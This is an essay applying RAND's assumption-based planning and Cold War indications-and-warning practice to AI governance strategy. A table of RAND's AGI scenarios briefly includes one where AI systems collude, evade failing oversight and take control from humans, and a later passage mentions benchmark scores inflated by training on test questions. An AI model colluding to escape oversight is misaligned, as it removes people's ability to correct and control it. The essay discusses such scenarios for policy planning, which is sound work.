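# Signposts and Warning Indicators in AI Governance Strategy

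## Where signposts and warning indicators come from

Signposts and warning indicators are observable signs that people choose in advance to tell whether events are unfolding as their plans require. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that one of a plan's assumptions has become more or less likely to fail. An indicator is anything observable that people track because it bears on a signpost or on an event they fear, such as an attack. Signposts come from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army around 1990. Indicators come from indications and warning, a practice that Western intelligence services began using in 1948 to get advance warning of a Soviet attack.

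Both are useful in AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements intended to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Strategists in this field have to act on assumptions they cannot yet confirm. A government that restricts exports of advanced chips assumes that developers abroad cannot build the strongest models without them. A company that promises stricter safeguards for more dangerous models assumes that its tests will catch the danger in time. Neither can be sure when it decides, and waiting until it is sure is also a choice, which usually favours whatever is already happening. Army planners and intelligence analysts faced the same difficulty and arrived at different answers.

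### Planning from assumptions

In the late 1980s the US Army had a long-range planning exercise called Army 21, which looked up to 30 years ahead. Its planners gathered data, extrapolated trends, picked those that seemed important, derived a "most likely" future world and planned for it. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) present their method as a response to the shortcomings of this procedure. They argue that planning from trends works well when the most likely world has roughly an even chance or better of coming about. In unsettled times its chance may be far smaller, and planners are then probably preparing for a world that will never arrive.

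This rests on a distinction between uncertainty about means and uncertainty about ends. For most of the Cold War, the Army could assume that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for another 10 or 20 years, and could debate how best to meet it. When the Soviet empire collapsed, the Army's purpose became uncertain even in the short term. One common remedy was to plan for a worst case that combined every known threat. Dewar and colleagues object that this leaves planners unable to tell which preparations to drop when one threat recedes. Their method ties each preparation to a single assumption.

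One of their examples shows why they distrust the most likely world. The Army's operational concept assumed that large American forces would stay in Europe. That assumption could have failed because the threat vanished, an enemy overran Europe, the host countries asked the troops to leave, American public opinion forced a withdrawal, or the United States disbanded its army. The threat did vanish, but planners would not have picked that beforehand as the most plausible of the five.

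The method has five steps:

1. Identify the load-bearing assumptions, which are the statements about the future whose failure would force major changes to the plan.
2. Find out which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could break them within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers.
3. Define signposts that will show each vulnerable assumption growing weaker or stronger.
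4. Define shaping actions, which are steps to stop an assumption from failing, or to make it fail where that would be better.
5. Define hedging actions, which are steps to take now so as to be better prepared if the assumption fails anyway.

The last three steps depend on the first two but can proceed in any order. The term "load-bearing" came later, replacing the "important" used in 1993. Dewar (2002), in a book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action because it helps only if the breakdown happens.

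A planner using the method starts with an existing plan and looks for places where it could fail. Dewar concedes that good planners already think about uncertainty, and presents the method mainly as a double-check, especially on assumptions that nobody wrote down. RAND's summary of the 2002 book traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Planners have to find these in documents, interviews and habits.

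By 2002, planners had applied the method in all the main branches of the US military, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. Wide use is weak evidence that the method works, and Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that they had little better evidence to offer. They wrote that following one plan over the years proves nothing unless a rival plan is carried out alongside it. They instead asked whether planners found the method useful and counted it a success by that standard, though planners can find a tool useful even if it does no good.

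Dewar's own examples are more informative. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed an unusually long economic boom was permanent. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to look at some downturns, but the market turned before that work was finished. Dewar concludes that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised. The case is fair evidence that the method can find a hidden assumption, but it also shows that finding one late leaves little time to hedge.

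### Watching for an attack

The other tradition comes from intelligence analysts whose main fear was war. Cynthia Grabo, a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, wrote a short public account of the field, *Warning Intelligence*, in 1987. *Warning Intelligence* dates the specialty to the crises of the late 1940s, particularly the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when small groups of analysts began to list what a foreign power would be likely to do before going to war. The items on such a list are indicators, and an indication is evidence that one of them is happening. Grabo thought "indication" was a good word for this because an indication only suggests what may come.

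*The Origins of Indications Intelligence* (Sayle, 2025) dates the start of the practice to a few weeks before the Berlin blockade. After the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, British analysts drew up a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany and shared it with Washington. American officials developed a much longer list, with 112 indicators. The Joint Intelligence Committee in London cut it to 81 and approved a paper on "Indications of Russian Preparedness for War". Lists like these included the recall of reserves, troops leaving their usual barracks and the readiness of aircraft.

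The agencies then quarrelled over who should watch the indicators. The State Department proposed an interdepartmental Watch Committee in early 1949, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) objected that this was its own job. Officials were still negotiating the committee's charter in June 1950 when North Korea invaded the South, an attack that took the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. The committee was at work by the end of that year and normally met once a week. From 1954 it had a National Indications Center with a permanent staff of 25, according to the CIA's *Monitoring of War Indicators*. According to the CIA's *Watchman for All Seasons*, the committee's members looked for preparations for an early attack on the United States, its forces overseas or its allies, and largely confined themselves to the Soviet Union, communist China and the allies of both.

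These watchers made two early discoveries that matter for anyone keeping a list of signs about AI. The first was that a Soviet move might be a reply to an American one, so an analyst who did not know what American forces were doing could raise a false alarm or miss a real one. The question went to the president and the National Security Council, which agreed to keep the committee informed of significant American actions.

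The other concerned how indications were added up. At the US Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, staff plugged each indication into a wall-mounted board, and an indicator changed from yellow to red to black as its indications accumulated. G. G. Crean, the chair of Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, inspected the board in March 1954 and was unconvinced. He found it easy to show a new airfield on the board but not a political situation. The staff weighted all indications equally. The whole board might turn black without a war following, because it could not show what Soviet leaders intended. The same objection applies to any AI risk dashboard whose users only count the triggered indicators.

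Warning analysts also separate two kinds of warning by what the recipient can still do. In Grabo's account, tactical warning comes when an attack is under way, or so close that the forces are moving or nobody can call them back. Commanders can use it to respond with whatever they already have in place. Strategic warning comes early enough for governments to take countermeasures, and ideally to prevent the attack. Grabo held that intelligence services that warn only at the last minute have failed. She also thought the best judgments usually come from evidence that analysts have reviewed over weeks or months. In her experience, few crises break out without earlier hints.

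The time available for strategic warning can shrink while the list of indicators stays the same. Sayle quotes a 1954 American estimate that there would be between 30 days and six months of warning if the Soviet Union mobilised fully before attacking, but that by 1957 there might be only a few hours, or none beyond what radar could detect. The intelligence chiefs responded by pressing for aerial photography of the Soviet Union, to see preparations that their existing sources missed.

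Grabo insisted that a warning counts only once a decision-maker has received it and believes it enough to act. In the National Intelligence University's current definition (2024), intelligence services likewise communicate threats and opportunities to prompt a response. Many warnings based on good analysis have failed because decision-makers did not receive them or did not believe them enough to act.

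The Watch Committee lasted until 1975. The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) notes that several studies had criticized the committee and its staff over the years, and responsibility eventually passed to a single National Intelligence Officer for Warning. According to Kimmelman's *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (2017), policymakers came to prefer tactical warning after the Cold War, which gives the details and timing of particular events, and in 2011 the director of national intelligence abolished the post. Kimmelman also argues that the old indicators no longer suffice, because they concern the planned movements of states and much of the danger now comes from elsewhere.

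### Two starting points, and what AI strategy can take from each

An assumption-based planner starts with a plan and identifies the assumptions it relies on, while a warning analyst starts with a feared event and works backwards to the steps that must come before it. Both methods produce lists of things to watch, but the lists have different strengths, and AI strategy needs both.

The warning analyst's approach worked as well as it did because the feared event was familiar. An army cannot invade on any scale without moving troops, fuel and aircraft, and analysts in 1948 had just lived through a world war full of examples. The worst outcomes people fear from AI have no comparable precedent. People also disagree about whether the event would be a system escaping its developers' control, a weapon that a small group could not have made without AI help, or a slow transfer of power to whoever owns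 the strongest models. For a loss of control in particular, no earlier case shows what the preparatory steps would be. An analyst could still write down 81 indicators of AI catastrophe, but most would be guesses about a mechanism nobody has observed.

Assumption-based planning avoids this problem because planners need to know only their own plan, not what the catastrophe would look like. For example, a plan might assume that only a handful of companies can train the strongest models. That assumption could fail in specific ways, such as through cheaper training methods or the theft of a finished model. But the method gives no signpost for a danger, even a large one, that affects none of the plan's stated assumptions, and the list of signposts will be poor if the plan is.

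The warning tradition is therefore useful to AI strategists mainly for its working practices. They can assign some people solely to study the signs in depth, as Grabo recommended. They can distinguish an indicator from evidence that it has appeared, and track their own side's moves along with everyone else's. The distinction between strategic and tactical warning also applies almost unchanged. A sign gives strategic warning if it appears while a legislature can still pass a law and a regulator can still hire staff. It gives tactical warning if it leaves a company time only to withdraw a model, which is of little use to a strategy that depends on new law. For dangers that have precedents, such as the theft of trade secrets or an attack on a power grid, analysts can also apply the warning method directly by listing the steps an attacker would have to take.

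### Shell and the Troll gas field

A decision at Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1980s shows all the parts together. The company was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from Troll, a giant field discovered off Norway in 1979 under some 300 metres of water. Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, tells the story in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), and Dewar and colleagues retell it in RAND's vocabulary of signposts and hedges. Shell's planners themselves worked with scenarios, so those terms are partly a classification applied after the fact.

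The case for the platform depended on gas keeping the price it had fetched for nearly ten years. Shell's planners saw how that price could fall. West European governments had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their oil and gas markets. If relations thawed, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would pull the price down. At the time, a thaw looked unlikely. Eide's *Americans look to Norwegian gas*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes how the Reagan administration pressed Norway to develop Troll faster so that Europe would buy less gas from Moscow.

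The planners asked what a thaw would have to look like inside the Soviet Union. They reasoned that Soviet leaders could loosen control only with a justification like Lenin's New Economic Policy, a limited retreat from state control in the 1920s, and they wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia" in which this happened. Their candidates for who might lead it included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow in 1985 as his chief economic adviser. As signposts, the two men were specific, public and hard to fake. They were also several steps away from the price of gas, since reform had to lead to a thaw, and the thaw to the end of the limit, before the assumption would break by that route.

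Shell had not waited for them before acting, because the scenario was plausible. It made an extra effort to cut the cost of the platform, and it declined to overinvest in new oil fields or buy other oil companies at premium prices, as its rivals were doing. It also began to design an oil-trading system, which normally takes years. Dewar and colleagues add a shaping action, research on a cleaner, high-performance gasoline that Shell could sell at a higher price if oil became cheap. By their own definition this looks more like a hedge, since a better gasoline would not help keep the price of oil up.

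Oil prices collapsed, and Shell, with the trading system running, bought reserves at half their price six months earlier. The gas assumption also failed. According to Eide's *Troll gas to the continent*, the Norwegian state company Statoil and its partners, including Shell's Norwegian subsidiary, closed the sale of Troll gas on 30 May 1986 in a buyer's market, after promising a lower price than in earlier contracts. Austvik (2002), in *Security-of-Gas-Supply; Norway, Russia and the EU*, calls the drop significant.

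But the 35 percent limit was still in place. Seven years later, Dewar and colleagues could say only that it now looked as though the limit would be removed. The price had dropped without the event that the signposts were meant to detect, although Statoil did worry about other sellers of cheap gas. The hedges still worked, because they prepared Shell for low prices whatever the cause.

The platform also went ahead. Norway's parliament approved the development in December 1986, and the Norwegian Petroleum Museum records that Shell became development operator for the Troll A platform. Tugs towed out the 472-metre structure in 1995. Either the cost-cutting had made the project sound at the lower price, or the project had depended less on the price than the planners thought. Schwartz gives no details of what Shell did once the scenario began to come true, so the published account does not show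 which explanation is right.

Planners also have an incentive to choose flattering examples when they describe their successes. The management magazine strategy+business credits Shell's scenarios about the energy crisis with helping the company outdo its rivals, but adds that Shell often seemed to ignore its own scenarios and might have avoided some extremely costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s by heeding them.

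## Finding the assumptions an AI strategy depends on

Shell's planners could name the assumption that worried them, which was about the price of gas. Most strategists cannot do this so easily. They can use the first two steps of assumption-based planning, which are to find the load-bearing assumptions and then the vulnerable ones among them.

### Collecting the assumptions

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. They deliberately leave open whether it is true. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, but somebody reached that figure by indirect measurement, so it could be wrong. A strategist should likewise treat "our rivals are nine months behind" as an assumption.

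The best place to start is a plan that has already forced its planners to choose. Dewar's team learned this when it tried the method on an early version of the Army's equipment programme, which ranked everything the Army would want if money were no object. The list covered nearly any future, so the assumptions behind it were too general to be useful. The team concluded that such a plan is ready for the method only after planners have cut it to fit a budget. Many statements of AI principles resemble that list. A government that promises both to promote innovation and to protect the public hasn't chosen between them, so nobody can tell from the promise what it expects to happen.

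Planners should therefore look for sentences that record a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because an army could have stressed defence, so the planner can ask what the plan's writers must believe about the world to prefer offence. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is less useful, since no army sets out to produce bad ones, and "We will develop AI responsibly" has the same problem. Interviews with the people who wrote the plan also help, as do their speeches and testimony and the studies that came before the plan.

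Some assumptions are explicit because the planners' superiors imposed them ("we have been told to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years") or the planners chose them. Others are implicit. Planners may not have noticed them, as the Army did not notice its assumption that American long-range weapons would at least match any enemy's. Or planners may know about an assumption but leave it unstated, as with the assumption that a separate US Army would still exist 15 years later. An AI company's safety plan probably makes a similar unstated assumption, that the company will still be among the leaders when the plan matters.

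To show that a strategy makes an implicit assumption, a planner has to point to the passages that rely on it, the damage its failure would do, and the lack of any guidance on what to do if it fails. The missing guidance is evidence because people who had thought of the failure would normally have written something about it.

The American debate over AI rests on hidden assumptions, according to Sullivan and Feldman (2026) in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. People who prioritize frontier innovation assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy. People who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. The two camps could therefore argue about policy without noticing that they disagree on this factual question.

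Dewar's team read the documents behind Army 21, the Army's draft concept for future operations, using September 1990 as a cut-off date, and interviewed the officers who had written it. The team and the officers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. The explicit ones are unsurprising, such as the assumption that the Army will fight jointly with the other services.

### The load-bearing test

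To test whether an assumption is load-bearing, planners suppose it is false and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly. The result often differs from ordinary judgments of importance. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and had spent much money and energy preparing to do so. But its operations would stay the same if it sometimes had to fight alone, so the assumption is not load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work is load-bearing, because its whole concept of operations would suffer without them.

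Dewar and colleagues published nine of their 23 assumptions, and in hindsight they thought only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably load-bearing. Nine is a small sample, but the result suggests that planners who test only the assumptions already written down will miss the most important ones.

The test also works on current arguments about AI. *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith ran, in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The advice depended on how much time participants thought there was to act. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The assumption of a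 first-mover advantage is therefore load-bearing for the aggressive strategy.

Planners should concentrate on assumptions about matters they do not control. A company's promise to pause if its tests show danger concerns its own conduct, but it rests on the assumption that the tests would show the danger. Planners should also be slow to delete any assumptions from the list. Dewar's team set no maximum length, though it said 2,000 assumptions is clearly too many, and it wanted leaders to approve any deletion. It considered the most valuable assumptions to be judgments that an organisation has come to treat as facts. These are also the easiest to delete because they seem obvious.

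### Five assumptions that AI strategies make

**The pace of progress.** In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy published research by David Roodman on whether economic growth could accelerate explosively this century. That year, weeatquince's post *How to think about an uncertain future* recommended assumption-based planning and similar tools to effective altruists. One commenter on the post argued that if Roodman's research had found explosive growth very unlikely, transformative AI would have been unlikely too, and the foundation would presumably have moved money from AI to other causes. The commenter was in effect applying the negation test. An assumption about pace often depends on another assumption. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect scaling laws to keep holding, meaning that models will go on improving predictably with more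 data and computing power. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years.

**The number of leading developers.** In January 2025 the US government issued its AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips to much of the world. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites the rule as a measure that could determine whether the world has few or many large computing clusters. Giving up chip sales for this purpose made sense only if building the strongest models required large numbers of such chips. Opinion on that point had changed quickly. Less than two years earlier, *AI and Geopolitics* (2023), by a RAND team with several of the same members, had argued that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

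The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers companies outside the EU that place AI systems or general-purpose models on its market. European legislators assumed that foreign developers want European customers enough to comply. If a leading developer kept its strongest model for its own use, or sold it everywhere except the EU, the Act would have much less influence over that developer.

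**The reliability of tests.** When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it reported that they were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A company that releases a model this close to that threshold is relying on its tests to show that the model hasn't already crossed it. If the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do, it might have crossed the threshold before release.

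**The willingness of rivals to cooperate.** In November 2023 the British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration promising to work together on AI risks. This approach relied on rivals continuing to take part. At a later summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the joint statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Strategists who write this assumption down tend to be thinking of their rivals, but they should also ask whether their allies and their own side will keep cooperating.

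A strategy can also depend less on such guesses. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, instead of planning to win a race or slow one down. Their strategy does not need a forecast of who leads, but it still needs some assumption about pace, because building resilience takes time.

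### What could fail, and by when

Planners cannot call an assumption vulnerable until they have a planning horizon, because over a long enough period every assumption is.

If leaders have not set the horizon, planners can set it to the length of the longest preparation that must begin now. In an example from Dewar's team, an organisation expects one of its assumptions to hold for 25 years and would need eight years to prepare for its failure. It can wait 17 years before starting, so it can leave that assumption out of the current plan. It expects another assumption to hold for only 20 years, and preparing for that failure would also take 20. That work has to start today, so the horizon is 20 years.

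For AI, the same reasoning can show that a government is already late. Suppose it needs four years to pass a law and staff a regulator, but the assumption behind its current policy could fail in two. Its planning horizon is then at least four years, and even if it starts now, the regulator might not be ready until two years after the assumption fails.

Planners collect what Dewar's team calls elements of change, which are events or conditions that differ from today, are plausible before the horizon and bear on the plan. Planners should ask what could happen, though most people slip into asking what will happen. Dewar's team warns that technologists tend to underestimate how fast things can change. It also cites the Swiss watchmakers, who made the first digital watch, decided that it had little to do with their trade, and lost their dominance to Japan. The team thought it almost better to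 use outsiders for this step, whereas step 1 needs people who know the organisation well.

The 2023 RAND paper sensibly includes a scenario called "Chinese Surprise", in which Chinese organisations announce a major new advance in AI, even though the experts consulted agreed that China was "highly unlikely" to produce one. Governments often skip this step. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that American policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends could take. Canada has started this kind of planning for AI. In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a full-day scenario exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Its report,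 *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately because timelines may be short.

### Asleep for 30 years

Dewar's Army 21 team collected its elements of change with a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between. They don't meet, so no dominant person can sway the group. Organisers usually want the experts to converge, but Dewar's team wanted a wide range of ideas and wanted to stop people from extrapolating from the news.

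It therefore asked them to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that no major nuclear war had taken place. They had to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of operating in the new world, but they could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about it, none of which could depend on the answer to another. The team was interested only in the questions. Nobody asked whether the sun still came up, because people use a limited number of questions to ask about things that might have changed.

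In the first round, each expert wrote questions alone. In the second, everyone saw the whole collection and chose ten again. In the third, the experts ranked their own ten and explained how each affected the Army's operations. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. All were at RAND and nearly half were serving officers, so the exercise could not show what people far from the Army would have asked.

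The team then matched questions with assumptions in discussion. It admitted that it had no systematic procedure for this. Four pairs went forward:

- The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. Is the United States still the world's policeman?
- The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility. Does any nation now have forces that threaten it?
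- The new concept will cover most of what the Army does. Has the Army taken on more missions at home?
- American long-range weapons will be effective. Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport?

The exercise would be easy to adapt to AI by shortening the sleep. Someone who woke after three years and had to guess how governments were regulating AI might ask whether a small company could train a leading model, or whether any government had ever stopped a model's release.

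### Ranking, and its danger

If too many pairs remain, Dewar's team recommends ranking them by risk, which is roughly the importance of the assumption multiplied by the probability that it will fail within the horizon. This formula can rank a minor assumption above one whose failure would wreck the plan. On an importance scale of 1 to 10, an assumption that scores 10 and has a 5 percent chance of failing has a risk of 0.5, while one that scores 2 and has a 50 percent chance of failing has a risk of 1.

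The team knew about this danger and noted that planners cutting their list in the 1980s would probably have dropped the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe. The team therefore wanted planners to resist cutting and to leave lower-ranked pairs for the next planning cycle.

Some other fields have moved further away from likelihood estimates. weeatquince, who disclaims any expertise as a historian, reports that a 1992 document on nuclear power stations recommended giving less weight to likelihood for risks with high impact and low probability. weeatquince also reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, the best risk managers in finance mostly dropped likelihood estimates and compared the size of each risk with the firm's vulnerability to it. A commenter objected that probabilistic forecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts in head-to-head contests, so their estimates deserve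 some weight. Planners can accommodate both points by using probability to decide which assumptions to examine first, but never to drop an assumption whose failure would make the plan fail. Deferring an assumption to the next planning cycle is also riskier for AI than it was for the Army, because the assumption may fail before that cycle begins.

### RAND's eight AGI scenarios

In 2025, Pavel and colleagues at RAND drew on assumption-based planning, RAND's own method, to think about how AGI might change the balance of power between states. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and revised them after testing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The eight final scenarios combine two patterns of development (several actors or one) with four outcomes (the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose, or development halts).

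| Scenario | What happens | An assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Many actors build AGI, and the United States and its allies gain most | Allies cooperate in denying chips to rivals |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China reach rough parity | AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can build it |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI spreads to many states and other groups | AGI is cheap and easy to build |
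| The Corked Bottle | A treaty slows AGI, and both great powers secretly evade it | A serious accident comes early enough to serve as a warning |
| The New '90s | The US government and American companies control AGI | The United States needs little help from other countries |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains most | AGI suits authoritarian governments better than democracies |
| The AGI Coup | AGI systems take control from humans | Oversight fails, and the systems can collude |
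| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China escalates, perhaps over Taiwan, to avoid falling behind for good | Leaders believe that being first is decisive |

The study carries out part of step 1. Pavel and colleagues clearly state the assumptions behind each scenario and sometimes question them. For example, they write that it is unclear whether technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage, because a country that follows quickly might do as well. But in the 1993 method, planners start with a real plan and ask what would make it fail. The 2025 team had no plan to test, so the assumptions it examined are those of imagined futures.

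The team set no planning horizon and did not rank the assumptions, so step 2 is mostly missing. It describes the method as a way to find signposts but lists none. It offers no shaping or hedging actions tied to particular assumptions, although its conclusion recommends investing in American leadership, alliances and safety. The team interviewed mainly AI experts and acknowledges that the experts' blind spots may have shaped the scenarios.

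The team also assumes that AGI is possible and will be transformative. This is the most load-bearing assumption, and none of the scenarios negates it. In the two where development halts, the cause is a treaty or a conflict. In *Advanced AI*, a European study from the same month, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) included futures in which capabilities plateau.

The scenarios are still useful to someone who has a plan. Cold War 2 requires AGI to be expensive and The Wild Frontier requires it to be cheap, so a government that relies on chip controls can see that its plan would fail in The Wild Frontier. The scenarios can therefore supply elements of change for step 2.

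### Is this only critical thinking?

When weeatquince recommended these tools, one reader's first impression was that they amounted to using critical thinking. Dewar's team would have agreed with much of this. They wrote that everything in assumption-based planning can be found in other planning treatises, though they found no identical method, and that the result depends on the insight and care of the people doing the work.

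The negation test goes beyond general advice to think hard, because it can overturn a planner's judgment of what is important, as it did with fighting alongside allies. Working through the Army's concept also brought out eight unwritten assumptions. An outsider can object to a particular line in a written list, which is difficult to do with someone's private reflections.

Nobody has shown that a team using the method finds more assumptions than an equally able team that spends the same number of days criticising the plan. Another commenter asked weeatquince for evidence that the US military is good at managing risk. The reply was largely that a large and dominant group deserves some initial trust, and that its approach is worth investigating before anyone dismisses it. That justifies trying the method, but it is only weak evidence that the method works. A government department could run the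 comparison cheaply by giving two teams the same AI strategy and having only one of them use the method.

### When assumptions fail together

The second objection is more serious for AI. If a plan's assumptions can fail in M ways, there are 2^M − 1 combinations of failures, or 1,023 when M is ten. Dewar's team examined only the M single failures because it thought that looking at every combination would paralyse the planners. It allowed exceptions where somebody could clearly show that a particular combination needed special attention.

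That shortcut is reasonable when failures are independent. Suppose a plan has four load-bearing assumptions, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a single event with a 5 percent chance would break all four, and separate causes raise each assumption's total chance of failing to 10 percent. The chance that all four fail is now about 1 in 20, or 500 times higher. But the chance that at least one fails drops from 34 percent to 23 percent, so a planner who considers only the chance of at least one failure would think the plan had become safer.

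Dewar's team noted, for example, that signs of a Soviet break-up in 1985 would have undermined assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases, containment and the future of NATO all at once. In AI, the obvious candidate is a system that takes over most AI research. Progress would be faster than lawmakers had planned for, existing tests could become inadequate for new models, and rivals who feared falling behind for good would have less reason to cooperate. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further, arguing that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes and that, once AI has mostly automated AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. That is probably too strong, since in simulations by RAND researchers competing blocs converged under some conditions and drew irreversibly apart under others. But the objection holds even if the leader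 does not always win, because it requires only that one advance can undermine several assumptions, which is hard to deny.

Hedges can also fail when several assumptions fail together. Planners who imagine only one assumption failing rely on the others to hold. For example, a company that worries about its tests may count on regulators to catch a dangerous model, while regulators who worry that their rules will arrive late may count on the company's tests. A single fast advance in AI could make both safeguards fail.

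Checking every combination is unnecessary, because planners can group failures by cause. For each element of change, they ask which assumptions it would break:

| Event | Assumptions it could break |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over most AI research | Pace of progress, reach of the law, reliability of tests, rivals' cooperation |
| Someone finds a cheap way to train strong models | Number of leading developers, reach of the law |
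| Thieves publish a leading model | Number of leading developers, reach of the law, rivals' cooperation |

Five assumptions can fail in 31 combinations, but planners using this table have only three extra worlds to work through. Özcan and colleagues used a related technique, morphological analysis, in which analysts list the main uncertainties and the values each could take, then keep the combinations that make sense. With either technique, planners should still examine each assumption alone, because it can also fail for reasons unrelated to the others.

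## Choosing signposts for each assumption

After listing the events that could break an assumption, planners have to work out what observable signs would show that each event was coming. This is step 3 of RAND's method. Dewar and colleagues wanted planners to do it even for a plan that needed no changes today, because someone has to notice if its assumptions start to weaken.

### Working back from the failure

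A strategy might assume that only a handful of companies can train the strongest models. That assumption would fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train them. To choose signposts, the planner imagines a small company selling a model as good as the leaders' and works backward from there. The company must have completed a training run at a fraction of the usual cost. Before that, researchers must have worked out the method, probably testing it on smaller models and publishing some results. Earlier events give more warning but are less certain to lead to the failure.

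Theft would break the same assumption by another route. Thieves would probe a company's staff and suppliers, then break into its network, and then publish the stolen model. The two routes share no early steps, so one early signpost cannot cover both. Dewar's team expected most assumptions to need several signposts, partly for this reason and partly to improve the odds of detecting any one threat.

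The planner can stop working backwards once further details no longer affect whether the assumption holds. Dewar's team imagined an Army that spent its time cleaning up environmental disasters, including a nuclear accident, instead of training for war. The signs that would help an engineer foresee that accident are of little use to Army planners, who need to know only that such accidents are plausible and could require troops. Similarly, someone worried about model theft doesn't need to predict which software flaw the thieves will exploit.

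Dewar's team required a signpost to be a clear indication, meaning unambiguous and not faked. The team's examples of deceptive signs were an enemy's false messages, a bank robber's unloaded gun and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. An AI company has reason to overstate what its model can do when it is looking for investors, and to understate it when the company is close to a regulatory threshold. A developer can also inflate its score on a public test by training the model on the questions. A long contract for a power station's output is much harder to fake because it costs real money.

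Planners also need to see the sign early enough to act, and to know who will watch for it. The Army's doctrine writers depended on assumptions about foreign technology, but intelligence and technology specialists were better placed to monitor it. Dewar's team therefore wanted planners to name a monitoring agency for each signpost and check that the agency was able to monitor it. This is harder for AI, because some of the best signs are visible only inside AI companies.

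These requirements often conflict, since the earliest signs tend to be the most ambiguous. Dewar's team allowed for signposts that planners start to watch only after another has appeared, which eases this conflict. A ministry could cheaply follow published research on low-cost training, and pay an outside laboratory to reproduce a result only when several papers report large savings.

### What the Army's planners found

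At an Army workshop, each group worked through one imagined world where a vulnerable assumption had failed. Participants found signposts much more easily for the two worlds about technology than for the two about politics.

In one technological world, other countries had acquired the means to defeat America's long-range weapons. The visible signs would be a demonstration of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth, then its appearance in a foreign army, then its spread to others. Specialists knew roughly how long a weapon takes to get from demonstration to service. For example, if that takes eight years, a demonstration in year 3 means the assumption should hold until about year 11. Dewar's team admitted that an opponent could misrepresent such signs, but judged them reasonably unambiguous and relatively predictable.

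Participants also listed a war in which the American weapons plainly failed, which would be a very clear sign but would come too late. The precedent was the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which anti-tank weapons had come as a surprise. Dewar's team concluded that the possibility of surprise was a reason to start some hedging actions without waiting for any signpost.

One of the political worlds had the United Nations replacing the United States as the main keeper of the peace. A UN intervention would be a genuine sign of this world, since no government would have much reason to fake one, but it would not be decisive, because the UN might step into one conflict for reasons peculiar to that conflict. Dewar's team thought that even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts, or in three of the next four, would leave room for doubt. UN troops had just gone to Croatia, but that was a struggle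 within one country and so was weak evidence that the UN would police the world. Participants also considered signs that the Army was turning towards domestic work, such as a worsening economy, violent unrest or a debate about national service. Despite a concerted effort, they found no single event that would clearly show this world had arrived.

The team was right to be cautious, because UN peacekeeping grew rapidly in the early 1990s and then shrank after failures in Somalia, Rwanda and Bosnia. A planner who had treated Croatia as proof would have been wrong. The team's alternative was to count each UN intervention as evidence for the change and each contrary case as evidence against it, and to use judgment to decide what collection of cases would be enough. Planners should make that judgment before the cases arrive, or they will be tempted to change the threshold to suit the plan.

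### Capability, market and diplomatic signposts for AI

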